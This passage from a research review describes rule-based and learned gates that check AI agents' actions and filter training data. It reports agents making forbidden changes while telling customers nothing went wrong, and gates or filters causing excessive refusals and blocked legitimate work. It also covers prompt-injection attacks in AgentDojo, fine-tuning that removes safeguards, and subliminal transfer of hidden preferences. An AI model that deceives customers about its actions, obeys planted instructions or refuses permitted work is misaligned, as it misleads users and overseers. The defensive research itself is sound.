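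The tools accept changes that the policy forbids. If the agent tries to cancel a ticket against the policy, the tool may check only that the reservation exists and then cancel it. The tool reports no error, and the agent may tell the customer that nothing went wrong. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested the small model GPT-4o mini and found that in 78% of its failures, the database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

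The benchmark also measures consistency. If an agent solves a task in c of n trials, the chance that k trials picked at random from those n are all successes is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. An agent that solves a task in 3 of 5 trials scores 60% for k = 1, but 30% for k = 2 and nothing for k = 4. GPT-4o mini's average over the 50 tasks fell from 29.6% for one trial to 8.0% for five, so it solved only four tasks every time. An operator who watches one successful conversation therefore learns little about the next.

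### Four hand-written gates

Reddy and colleagues placed four short programs between the agent and its tools. Each program reads the proposed call and the current database, then either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The agent can use that reason to try something else. None of the programs uses a language model, and a program that crashes does not block the call.

The agent succeeded in 105 of 250 trials (42.0%) with the gates, compared with 74 (29.6%) without them. The team then repeated the test with new random seeds and three times as many trials, and the gates raised the success rate from 30.8% to 43.1%. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be luck. But the repeat test used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gates would work as well on new ones.

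Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. We would expect this pattern if the gates caused the improvement.

The team also pooled the blocks from several runs and checked whether each was correct. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's own solution to the task avoids the blocked change.

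| Gate | What it blocks | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a reservation that fails the rules on fare, timing, insurance or flights already flown | 161 | 161 |
| Read first | Changing a record that the agent has not read in this session | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | Charging the wrong price for bags, or removing them against the policy | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers on a reservation | 9 | 9 |

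The cancellation gate was right every time, while the baggage gate was right in about 5% of cases and caused 40 of the 60 false blocks. Programmers wrote both gates as explicit rules from the same policy. Because a fixed gate applies the same rule every time, the baggage gate kept repeating the same error.

Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the improvement to the cancellation gate, but their own removal test gives weaker support for this. Removing that gate from a set of five lowered success by 2 points, far less than the 12.4 points that the four gates had added. Removing any one of the others raised success, even the passenger gate, which had made no false blocks. Some of these small differences may be noise.

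The cancellation gate's advantage is clearest in a task where the customer lies about the booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the gates, the agent handled this task correctly in all 16 trials across several models and settings, while no configuration without gates had more than 1 success in 16. The gate reads the booking time from the database, so the customer's lie doesn't affect its result.

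In another task, the agent kept proposing the forbidden change, the gate refused it each time, and the agent failed all five trials. After a gate blocks a wrong action, the agent still has to find the right one. The reason given with each refusal may help it do so, but Reddy and colleagues didn't test how much of the gain came from these reasons. They also didn't test whether stronger wording of the same rules in the agent's instructions would have worked as well.

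### Tools that check for themselves

Many tools already block forbidden changes. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tool that cancels an order first checks that the order is still pending. If it isn't, the tool returns an error to the agent and changes nothing. A gate with the same condition would only repeat the check.

Reddy and colleagues tested gates on eight retail tasks. Agents succeeded in 40 of 64 trials without the gates and 37 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. They trace most of the drop to a bug in their gate, which blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted, so even a redundant gate can do harm. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, their gate blocked nothing in 200 tasks because most bad calls there already produced errors.

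The airline test suits gates unusually well. Its tools are permissive, its database contains the facts needed to apply the rules, its scoring detects silent errors, and its tasks put pressure on the agent to break the rules. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark with all these features and found none. The choice of tasks matters just as much within the airline test, where the same gates raised success by 30 points on eight tasks that the team had picked for this kind of failure. A company whose tools already check their preconditions should expect a smaller gain than on either the full test or those eight tasks.

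### Stronger models

GPT-4o mini is a weak model, and a better one might follow the policy without help. Reddy and colleagues also ran the four gates with GPT-5.2, and success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They call this result suggestive. It rests on five trials per task without a replication, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. Performance fell on three tasks after a gate had blocked something, perhaps because they had chosen the gates for the weaker model.

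Another group has since found a similar gain for the same model. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a gate called FORGE and ran it on all the airline and retail tasks with three models, four times each.

FORGE keeps a graph of everything that has happened in a conversation, with a link from each message, tool call or result to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. A rule can then refer to an action's whole history. One of its rules, for an action a, is

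deny(a) ⟸ external(a) ∧ tainted(a) ∧ secret(a).

FORGE blocks a message to an outsider if the message depends on both untrusted text and secret data, no matter how many steps earlier either entered. This rule generalizes Schneider's rule about sending after a read by tracking the particular data an action may depend on. In the airline test, one rule blocks a booking with checked bags unless the customer asked for bags.

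| Model | Airline, without FORGE | Airline, with FORGE | Retail, without FORGE | Retail, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Average | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The gain was largest for GPT-5.2, which had the lowest score without FORGE, while the model that did best on the airline tasks got slightly worse. FORGE blocked something in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model. The success rate in those 33 rose by 31 points, which accounts for nearly all of the average gain. As models improve, a gate of this kind will probably find less to block and add less to the success rate. It may still be worth keeping, since the remaining violations may be serious and a decision typically took less than a millisecond.

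### Turning a written policy into rules

A gate that enforces a long policy needs many rules, and someone has to write them. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model for part of this work in *NOMOS*, a compiler that turns a policy document into rules for a gate. The model has 26 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a company's own machines.

The compiler first splits the policy into clauses. The language model then proposes rules for each clause. It may use only existing tools and conditions from a list a person wrote beforehand, such as "the ticket is basic economy" or "the customer has confirmed". The model's proposals vary between attempts, so the compiler runs this step five times. An ordinary program then repairs or rejects faulty proposals, merges duplicates and drops any that only a minority of the five attempts produced. Finally, the compiler writes out the remaining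 rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

A rule either forbids a tool call while a condition holds or requires one to be met before the call. The gate checks conditions only against tool results and the customer's own messages, so it ignores an agent's claim that the customer has agreed.

The retail policy tells the agent to identify the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is logged in, including the two tools that look customers up. Those two tools are the only way to log anyone in, so no conversation could have got past the first step. The checking program caught this defect by comparing the tools that the rule blocks with the tools that can satisfy its condition, and it removed the two lookup tools from the rule.

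Other proposals required the customer's confirmation before the agent could even look up a flight. Some relied on a detail that the tool call doesn't contain. One group required a login at the airline, which has no login tool.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rules | 79 | 53 |
| Rejected | 27 | 3 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |

Most proposals were dropped because the model had produced the same rule several times, so the defect rate is more informative. Of the proposals, 29 of 79 for airlines and 7 of 53 for retail had structural faults, and the program could repair some of them. Yu and colleagues also ran a separate batch of proposals with every check switched off. In that batch, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules that the compiler produced could not work.

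These checks examine each rule's structure, not its meaning. In a telecom test, the policy required the agent to confirm that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by applying the rules to conversations recorded without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully. The checks also examine rules one at a time, so two rules can pass even if each blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other.

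A subtler error remained in the airline rules. The policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and the compiled rule blocks every call to the tool that changes flights for these bookings. But the policy also allows these customers to move to a better cabin on the same flights, which requires the same tool, so the gate blocked some upgrades that it should have allowed. The reference rules that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand contained the same mistake, so a comparison between the two sets would have counted these false blocks as correct.

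### Violations and success with compiled rules

Yu and colleagues counted violations by applying their hand-written reference rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, to the calls that changed the database.

| | Calls that changed data | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 | 66.3% |
| Airline, with gate | 116 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 | 30.8% |
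| Retail, with gate | 582 | 40 | 6.9% |

The size of this effect depends partly on how one reads the policy. The agent must get an explicit "yes" before it changes anything, but the policy is unclear on whether one "yes" covers several changes announced together. The reference rules require a separate "yes" for each. If one is enough for all of them, the airline rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the retail rate from 13.6% to 5.3%. The reduction is still large, but much of what was counted as misconduct at first was a second change made on the same approval.

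Over half of the remaining retail violations came from two clauses that the compiler didn't turn into rules, one about where refunds go and one about exchanging an item for itself. The compiler had produced candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. A gate can't enforce a clause missing from its rules, and a checker that lacks the clause can't count violations of it.

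The airline agent also made only about a third as many changes with the gate in place. An agent that did nothing would have no violations, so task success is a useful second measure. On the airline tasks, success rose from 39.2% to 47.6% for a single trial and from 20.0% to 32.0% for five trials in a row, but both gains could be due to chance. The gains for two, three and four trials in a row were statistically significant. In retail, success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which was not a significant difference.

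Even the success score partly rewards inaction. When the team repeated the airline test with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, or 117 of 250 conversations. But the gated agent changed the database only 28 times in total, so in at least 89 of the 117 successes it made no change. Refusing the request is evidently the right answer in many of the airline tasks, and a gate makes that answer easier to reach. The results would differ for a company whose customers mostly ask for permitted things.

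### A language model as the checker

Instead of a compiler, a company could use a learned gate, which is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges each change before it happens. Yu and colleagues built one based on the design of an earlier system, PolicyGuard, and ran it on the same airline tasks.

| | Compiled rules | Model as checker |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one trial | 47.6% | 47.2% |
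| Success in five trials in a row | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Average time per conversation | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |
| Extra model calls in 250 conversations | 0 | 347 |

Neither difference in success is significant, and 50 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. The compiled gate was clearly faster, taking about three millionths of a second per decision, while the other checker needed a model call for every proposed change. Success also depended on the quality of the checking model. With a model that ran on the company's own machines, the rate of success in five trials in a row fell to 16.0%, significantly below the rate with the compiled rules.

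A system can use both kinds of check. JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), uses code to check facts in the database, such as dates and amounts, and a learned judge for questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. The paper compares eleven agents with and without these checks, though not every agent on every benchmark. On the airline tasks, the rate of success in three trials in a row was higher with the checks for four of six agents and lower for two.

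The gains were larger in τ²-bench's telecom part, where the agent guides customers through phone repairs and often gives up too early. Before the agent hands a customer over to a person, JevAct checks whether it has skipped any steps and, if so, sends it back with a list of them. All eight agents improved, and the share of tasks they passed three times in a row rose by an average of 17 points. Claude Opus 5.5, initially the strongest, went from 74.6% to 82.5%. Some of this gain may reflect a weak starting point. Without JevAct, Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 39.5% of the tasks three times in a row, whereas the best published systems already pass more than 98% of them, which is why Palumbo and colleagues left out the telecom tasks.

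JevAct also shows how a system can nudge an agent towards a duty that, according to the theory, no gate can force it to perform. But its refusals aren't final. After two rejected attempts at a change, or one rejected handover, the next proposal goes ahead without a check. This keeps the agent from getting stuck in a loop, but it also lets a persistent agent carry out a forbidden change, so the system doesn't offer the guarantee of an ordinary fixed gate.

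### The cost to legitimate tasks

Success mostly went up with gates in the airline tests, because a forbidden change makes the final database wrong and counts as a failure anyway. Gates could still lower success in other kinds of work, where they can't always distinguish a legitimate action from a forbidden one.

AgentDojo, another public benchmark, measures this drawback. Its agents do office and banking tasks, and some of the documents and messages they read contain instructions planted by an attacker. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one page of rules for each of its four areas and compiled them. The central rule is that the agent may act only on targets the user has named. In banking, it may also pay anyone who already appears in the account's history.

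| Area | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, with gate | Legitimate tasks completed, no gate | Legitimate tasks completed, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Team messaging | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses in legitimate work range from 5 to 76 points. The travel and banking losses could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. In team messaging, a user may ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The user hasn't given the article's address, so the agent has to find it in a message, which is also where an attacker would put a malicious address. The gate blocks both addresses because its rule checks only whether the user named the target.

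The gate allowed some payments that attackers caused, even where the table shows a zero. In 8 of the 288 attacks on the banking agent, the agent sent money to somebody already in the account's history, which the rule allowed. These cases don't count as successful attacks because the money didn't reach the attacker's account.

Researchers have tried several designs to reduce the number of legitimate tasks lost to gates. An early one, CaMeL, has the agent plan its steps before it reads any untrusted data and then tracks where that data may go. Yu and colleagues report that it stopped every attack for some models, but task completion fell by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. Progent, a later system, applies fixed checks to each tool call but has a language model write new rules for every user request, which should fit the rules to the task. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent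 on the banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 62.5%.

Most of the attacks that got past Progent involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month". Such a request doesn't include the recipient's account, so rules derived from it can't restrict who gets the money. NOMOS blocked those attacks, but in one task it also blocked the real payment, because the account number appeared only in the bill. This comparison comes from a competing team and covers only Progent's automatic version, with a small model and 16 banking tasks. Progent's developers report a drop of only 3 points in their own tests.

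Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules in FORGE, using the same enforcement software for both. Their baseline was a GPT-4o agent that saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results. It completed 83.7% of legitimate tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. The first set of rules blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. It cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of its tasks. The second set checks whether the user requested this particular action and where its target came from. Attacks succeeded almost as rarely, at 0.9%, and the agent completed 62.5% of its tasks.

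Attackers who tailor their attempts to a particular defence have defeated many published filters, so low attack success rates on a standard benchmark may not hold against them.

These scores also treat all failed tasks alike, so a bounced rent payment counts the same as a missing article summary. None of the tests measures how much a false block harms the person affected, whether through lost money, lost time or a missed flight. A company that wants to weigh false blocks against violations will have to supply its own figures for the harm each causes.

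The tests don't show what a human reviewer would add, either. In one of Yu and colleagues' airline conversations, the customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's first tool call failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again, and the gate blocked it because the failed call had used up the confirmation. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it apologised and transferred her to an employee. The employee could probably have made the booking in a minute, but the benchmark ends at the transfer and doesn't simulate that step.

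### Thresholds on financial decisions

Banks have long used hard limits on decisions. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), by researchers at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, tested such limits on a language model. The researchers generated 300 artificial cases, including credit applications and fraud alerts, each with a risk score between 0 and 1, a file-completeness score, an amount, and warning flags. The model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each case.

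In one condition, the model received the policy as text and applied it itself. In the other, a program checked the following rules in order before asking the model, and applied the first one that matched.

| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| Risk above 0.9 and a sanctions flag | Decline |
| Risk above 0.85 and at least three flags | Escalate |
| Amount above 1 million dollars and risk above 0.7 | Escalate |
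| File less than 15% complete | Defer |
| Money-laundering flag and risk above 0.7 | Decline |
| Insider flag | Escalate |
| At least two severe flags and risk above 0.6 | Decline |

After the model answered, the program also checked how complete the file was. If it was less than 30% complete, the program replaced the model's decision with "escalate" when the risk was above 0.7 and with "defer" otherwise.

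The order of the rules matters here too. Suppose a case has a money-laundering flag, no other flag and a risk of 0.8. If the amount is 20,000 dollars and the file is reasonably complete, the program declines it. If the amount is 2 million dollars, the rule about large amounts matches first and the program escalates the case to a person.

The program decided 32.7% of the cases, and the model decided the rest. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 90.9%. The paper's preferred measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, rose from 0.433 to 0.884. It is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for guesses, and it is harder than accuracy to inflate by favouring the most common answer.

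This result is weaker evidence for gates than it looks, because the correct answers also come from threshold rules on risk, flags and completeness. The test therefore partly measures how well one set of thresholds agrees with another. A bank's real cases have no such answer key. The condition with gates also included other changes, such as having the model generate three candidate decisions and enforcing a minimum standard for its reasons. The paper reports results with some of these additions removed, but not with the gates removed, so the gates' share of the improvement is unknown.

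The thresholds helped less when the cases were harder. The coefficient with gates fell to 0.534 when many cases were moved close to the limits. It fell to 0.285 when information was removed from the files, not far above the 0.204 that the model reached with the text policy alone. A gate can detect that a file is incomplete and defer it, but it can't recover the missing information.

The model also remained sensitive to wording. Reordering the facts and softening the language about risk changed its decision in 33.3% of cases when it had the text policy, and in 26.0% when it had the gates and the other additions. The thresholds use only the numbers and flags, so wording can't affect the cases they settle beforehand.

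de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González were most interested in deferrals, because somebody has to pick up a deferred case and needs to know what is missing. With the text policy, 27% of deferrals were too vague to help, and with the gates only 7% were. The difference in this rate could be chance, since the model with the text policy deferred few cases. The scoring also favoured the gates, because every deferral that a gate produced received a perfect score by convention. Of the deferrals that the model still wrote itself, about 41% were too vague.

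A gate's standard text gives the reader the completeness score, the limit and what would resolve the case, which is more useful than a remark that the matter is complex. But a program evaluated the model's explanations by checking for features such as numbers, the word "because" and a minimum length, and no reviewer tried to use them to settle a case.

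## Training experiments with filters on data

The gates in the last section checked what an agent was about to do. A gate on training data acts before the model exists, and most of its errors aren't visible from watching the gate work. To measure its effect, researchers usually have to train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, then compare them.

### Checks on each new batch

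The simplest data gates protect prediction models that a company retrains every day or week on new records. Such a gate compares each batch with a schema, which lists the expected columns and the type of value in each, such as a date or an amount. The schema can also set allowed ranges for values, a maximum share of missing values, and a limit on how much a batch may differ from the previous one.

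Breck and colleagues described Google's system for checking machine-learning data in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019). Hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data a day. The guide to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists problems that its validation tool can find, including empty fields, values outside the expected range, and correct answers that have slipped in among the inputs, where the model can copy them.

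All of this depends on the expectations in the schema staying correct. Suppose a shop retrains a fraud model every week on its latest 10,000 orders, about 4% of which come from abroad. An engineer remembers a bug that recorded domestic orders as foreign, so she sets the gate to block any batch with more than 8% foreign orders. If the bug returns and mislabels 6% of the domestic orders, the recorded share rises to 9.8% and the gate blocks the batch. The table shows the same limit and bug after the shop's customers have changed.

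| True share of foreign orders | Recorded without the bug | Verdict | Recorded with the bug | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, when the engineer sets the limit | 4.0% | Allow | 9.8% | Block |
| 12%, after the shop starts delivering to a neighbouring country | 12.0% | Block | 17.3% | Block |
| 1%, after the shop stops most foreign deliveries | 1.0% | Allow | 6.9% | Allow |

At 12%, the gate blocks every good batch, and the engineer will soon find out because the fraud model stops getting new data. At 1%, the gate lets the bug through, and probably nobody notices.

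A limit on the change from one week to the next works better. If the gate blocks any batch whose foreign share differs from last week's by more than 3 percentage points, it catches the bug in all three rows, and somebody only has to approve the first batch after the new deliveries begin. But if the bug spreads slowly, adding 2 points a week, every batch passes. When a programmer fixes the bug, the gate blocks the first correct batch because its foreign share differs too much from the previous week's.

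The gate can detect that the data has changed, but not whether the change is an error. TensorFlow (2018) leaves this decision to developers, who either repair the data or update the schema if the data has changed naturally. *Deequ: Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines*, from Amazon, describes software that suggests thresholds from past measurements, so the engineer doesn't have to pick a number. But if the past data already contained the bug, the suggested threshold may allow for it.

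### A word list for the web

Language models learn from web pages, which have no columns to check, so developers filter the pages by content. The easiest way is to use a list of forbidden words. C4, a large collection of English web pages from 2019, leaves out every page that contained a word on a list of "bad" words. The list's original purpose was to keep a search engine from suggesting those words to users.

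Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the word list to see what it had removed. The list removed about 8% of the pages, cutting them from 395 million to 365 million, but about 21% of the text, which fell from 198 billion tokens (words or punctuation marks) to 156 billion. One listed word was enough to remove a page, and longer pages have more chances to contain one.

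The team sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics.

They then used a statistical model to estimate which dialect of English each page was written in.

| Dialect | Pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
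| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The dialect model was trained on tweets, so it may misjudge some web pages, and it does not identify who wrote them. Still, the gap is very large. The filter was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The team read samples of the removed pages and found that 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were harmless. Several of these harmless pages were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

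The word list also misses a lot of hateful text, since people can write it without using any listed word. Dodge and colleagues advised against using such lists to filter web data. They expected models trained on C4 to handle text by and about minorities poorly, but they didn't train models with and without the list to test this.

Some later filters remove pages based on where they come from instead of which words they contain. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) used a list of about 3.7 million adult web addresses. This approach doesn't remove medical pages for their vocabulary, and people and programs update the list two or three times a week, so it is less likely to become outdated. But the list also includes whole sites, among them some social networks, because their users may post adult material. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions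 During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers still rely on simple rules that remove particular addresses or explicit profanity.

### A word list followed by a classifier

Another way to reduce false blocks is to flag suspicious documents with the word list, then remove only those that a classifier also flags. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used published papers on topics such as virus engineering as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material.

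First, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had selected as relevant. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their biology papers were in the relevant ones, which left 6,178 terms. A program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training set.

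The word list found 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. The classifier then read the flagged documents. The team set a very cautious limit, removing a document if any part scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the final stage of training, the two steps together removed 5.0% of the documents, compared with 9.4% for the word list alone. With a limit of 0.5, they would have removed 2.0%.

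The word list is a fixed gate and the classifier is a learned one. Building both and running them over all the data added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using different filters in the main stage of training and in a shorter final stage. They tested the models' dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions. Some were easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model didn't see the four options together, and a program checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% in both tests.

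| Main stage | Final stage | Dangerous knowledge, multiple choice | Dangerous knowledge, options not shown | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

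All four filters lowered the second score to about the level of guessing, with little or no loss of general ability. The multiple-choice score stayed about 10 points above guessing, perhaps because some questions still contained clues. The classifier made surprisingly little difference to dangerous knowledge, so its main benefit was letting the developers keep more of their data.

### Whether the knowledge stays out

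A developer can also train a finished model to withhold dangerous knowledge. But if the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), which usually removes this protection quickly. The protection from filtering lasted much longer. After O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, the models still had less of the dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered model. The team estimates that filtering is more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore any of the knowledge, but it quickly broke the protection that the team had added to other models after training.

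The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors, so the need for computing power would hardly stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good data is the bigger obstacle, since the experts' papers and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce. They didn't test how hard it would be to collect truly dangerous material.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the team gave the filtered models a paper's abstract, the models could answer questions about it well. An agent that can search the web may therefore find what the filter removed. Adding a method that disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics stopped the models from using supplied text this way, but nothing the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

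Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered training data more precisely by using a classifier to mark individual tokens. A document filter has to keep or remove a whole history article, even if only one paragraph is about a disease. In one version of the token-level method, the model reads the marked tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In another, a neutral placeholder replaces them.

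The researchers used medicine as the unwanted subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When tokens were replaced, the largest models predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

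The filter also affected how well the models learned to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained them to decline health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with the placeholder version refused health questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The choice of data filter can therefore cause false blocks in the finished model.

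When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it removes more useful text. Filtering worked better as their models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse in much larger models, which may learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal training on filtered data with steps that pushed the model away from predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the model's medical knowledge as after filtering alone. This method is more than a gate because it also uses the unwanted text in training.

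These comparisons are possible only because the researchers also trained an unfiltered model. Models in use often have no unfiltered version to compare against. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left certain viral genomes out of its training data, and other researchers later improved some of its risky abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. But as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter.

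Developers often don't publish enough for outsiders to judge their filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that their documentation often omits how much data they filtered. For example, the filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, but gives no amounts or error rates.

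### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering training data is much less effective at preventing unwanted behaviour than at keeping knowledge out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic text, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest this is because a model needs specific facts, found in only a small share of documents, to explain how to modify a virus, but needs no rare facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both conclude that filtering works best on broad fields of knowledge, but they are not independent confirmation because both rely partly on the *Deep Ignorance* experiment.

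*No Safe Dose* (2026) describes image models that still produced unsafe images after training on data in which a safety filter had flagged nothing. The result held with other filters, which makes it less likely that the first filter had just missed some unsafe pictures. With real photographs instead of synthetic ones, 23.1% of the output was unsafe. Later fine-tuning on only safe images made every model less safe, whereas in *Deep Ignorance* harmless fine-tuning did not restore the biological knowledge that had been filtered out.

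Language models can become less safe in the same way. *DataShield* (2026) reports tests on 10,000 examples from each of two ordinary sets of instructions and answers. The researchers scored each example for how much it might weaken a model's safety and removed the riskiest 20%. Filtering helped, but after fine-tuning on one filtered set, the model Llama 3 complied with 60% of harmful requests in one test, up from 12.75% before fine-tuning. A set of examples can do harm even if no single example looks harmful, and a fixed filter removes 20% regardless of how much risk remains in the other 80%.

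### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an even harder case for data gates, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and repeat it with other settings. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A strict format check removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model trains on the remaining lists, and the researchers ask it for its favourite animal. In some cases, it says "cat" much more often than before training, although the lists never mention cats.

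Nief and colleagues used 10,000 number lists per experiment and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. When the teacher's favourite animal was the wolf, the model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards, if both training and testing used its default instruction, which identifies it as Qwen. Training had no effect for some animals, such as dolphins.

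The effect depended strongly on the training method. Nief and colleagues first trained the student models with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The size of this addition is called the rank. With the default instruction, the share for wolves was 1.0% at rank 2, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the parameters.

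The effect also depended on the instruction before each question. When the training examples and the test questions both began with an instruction saying that the model was ChatGPT, the rank 8 student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. When the instruction in the test questions said Qwen instead, the same student mentioned wolves in 0.9%. An auditor who tested it with only the Qwen instruction would have missed the effect.

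Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile and mostly a by-product of LoRA. Their evidence is good for the open models they studied. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation applies to those models.

The teacher and the student normally have to start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A preference for cats slightly shifts which numbers the teacher produces, in a way that depends on its parameters. A student with the same starting parameters can reproduce that shift by acquiring the same preference, while a different model would probably reproduce it another way. Results for pairs of different models have been mixed.

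Student models can pick up preferences from ordinary text as well as from numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), they did so from faithful paraphrases. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to it and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it. But *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* states that paraphrasing destroys the signal. Both claims may be true, because paraphrases written by the teacher model can carry its traits, while rewording a finished dataset may remove them.

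A filter that looks for mentions of the trait can't stop this, because the data contains none. Nief and colleagues cite a more targeted remedy, which is to skip the tokens where the teacher and the student would have made different predictions. This removed the effect in earlier experiments, but it requires access to both models. Another idea is data attribution, which estimates how much each training example influenced a behaviour, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it doesn't work reliably.

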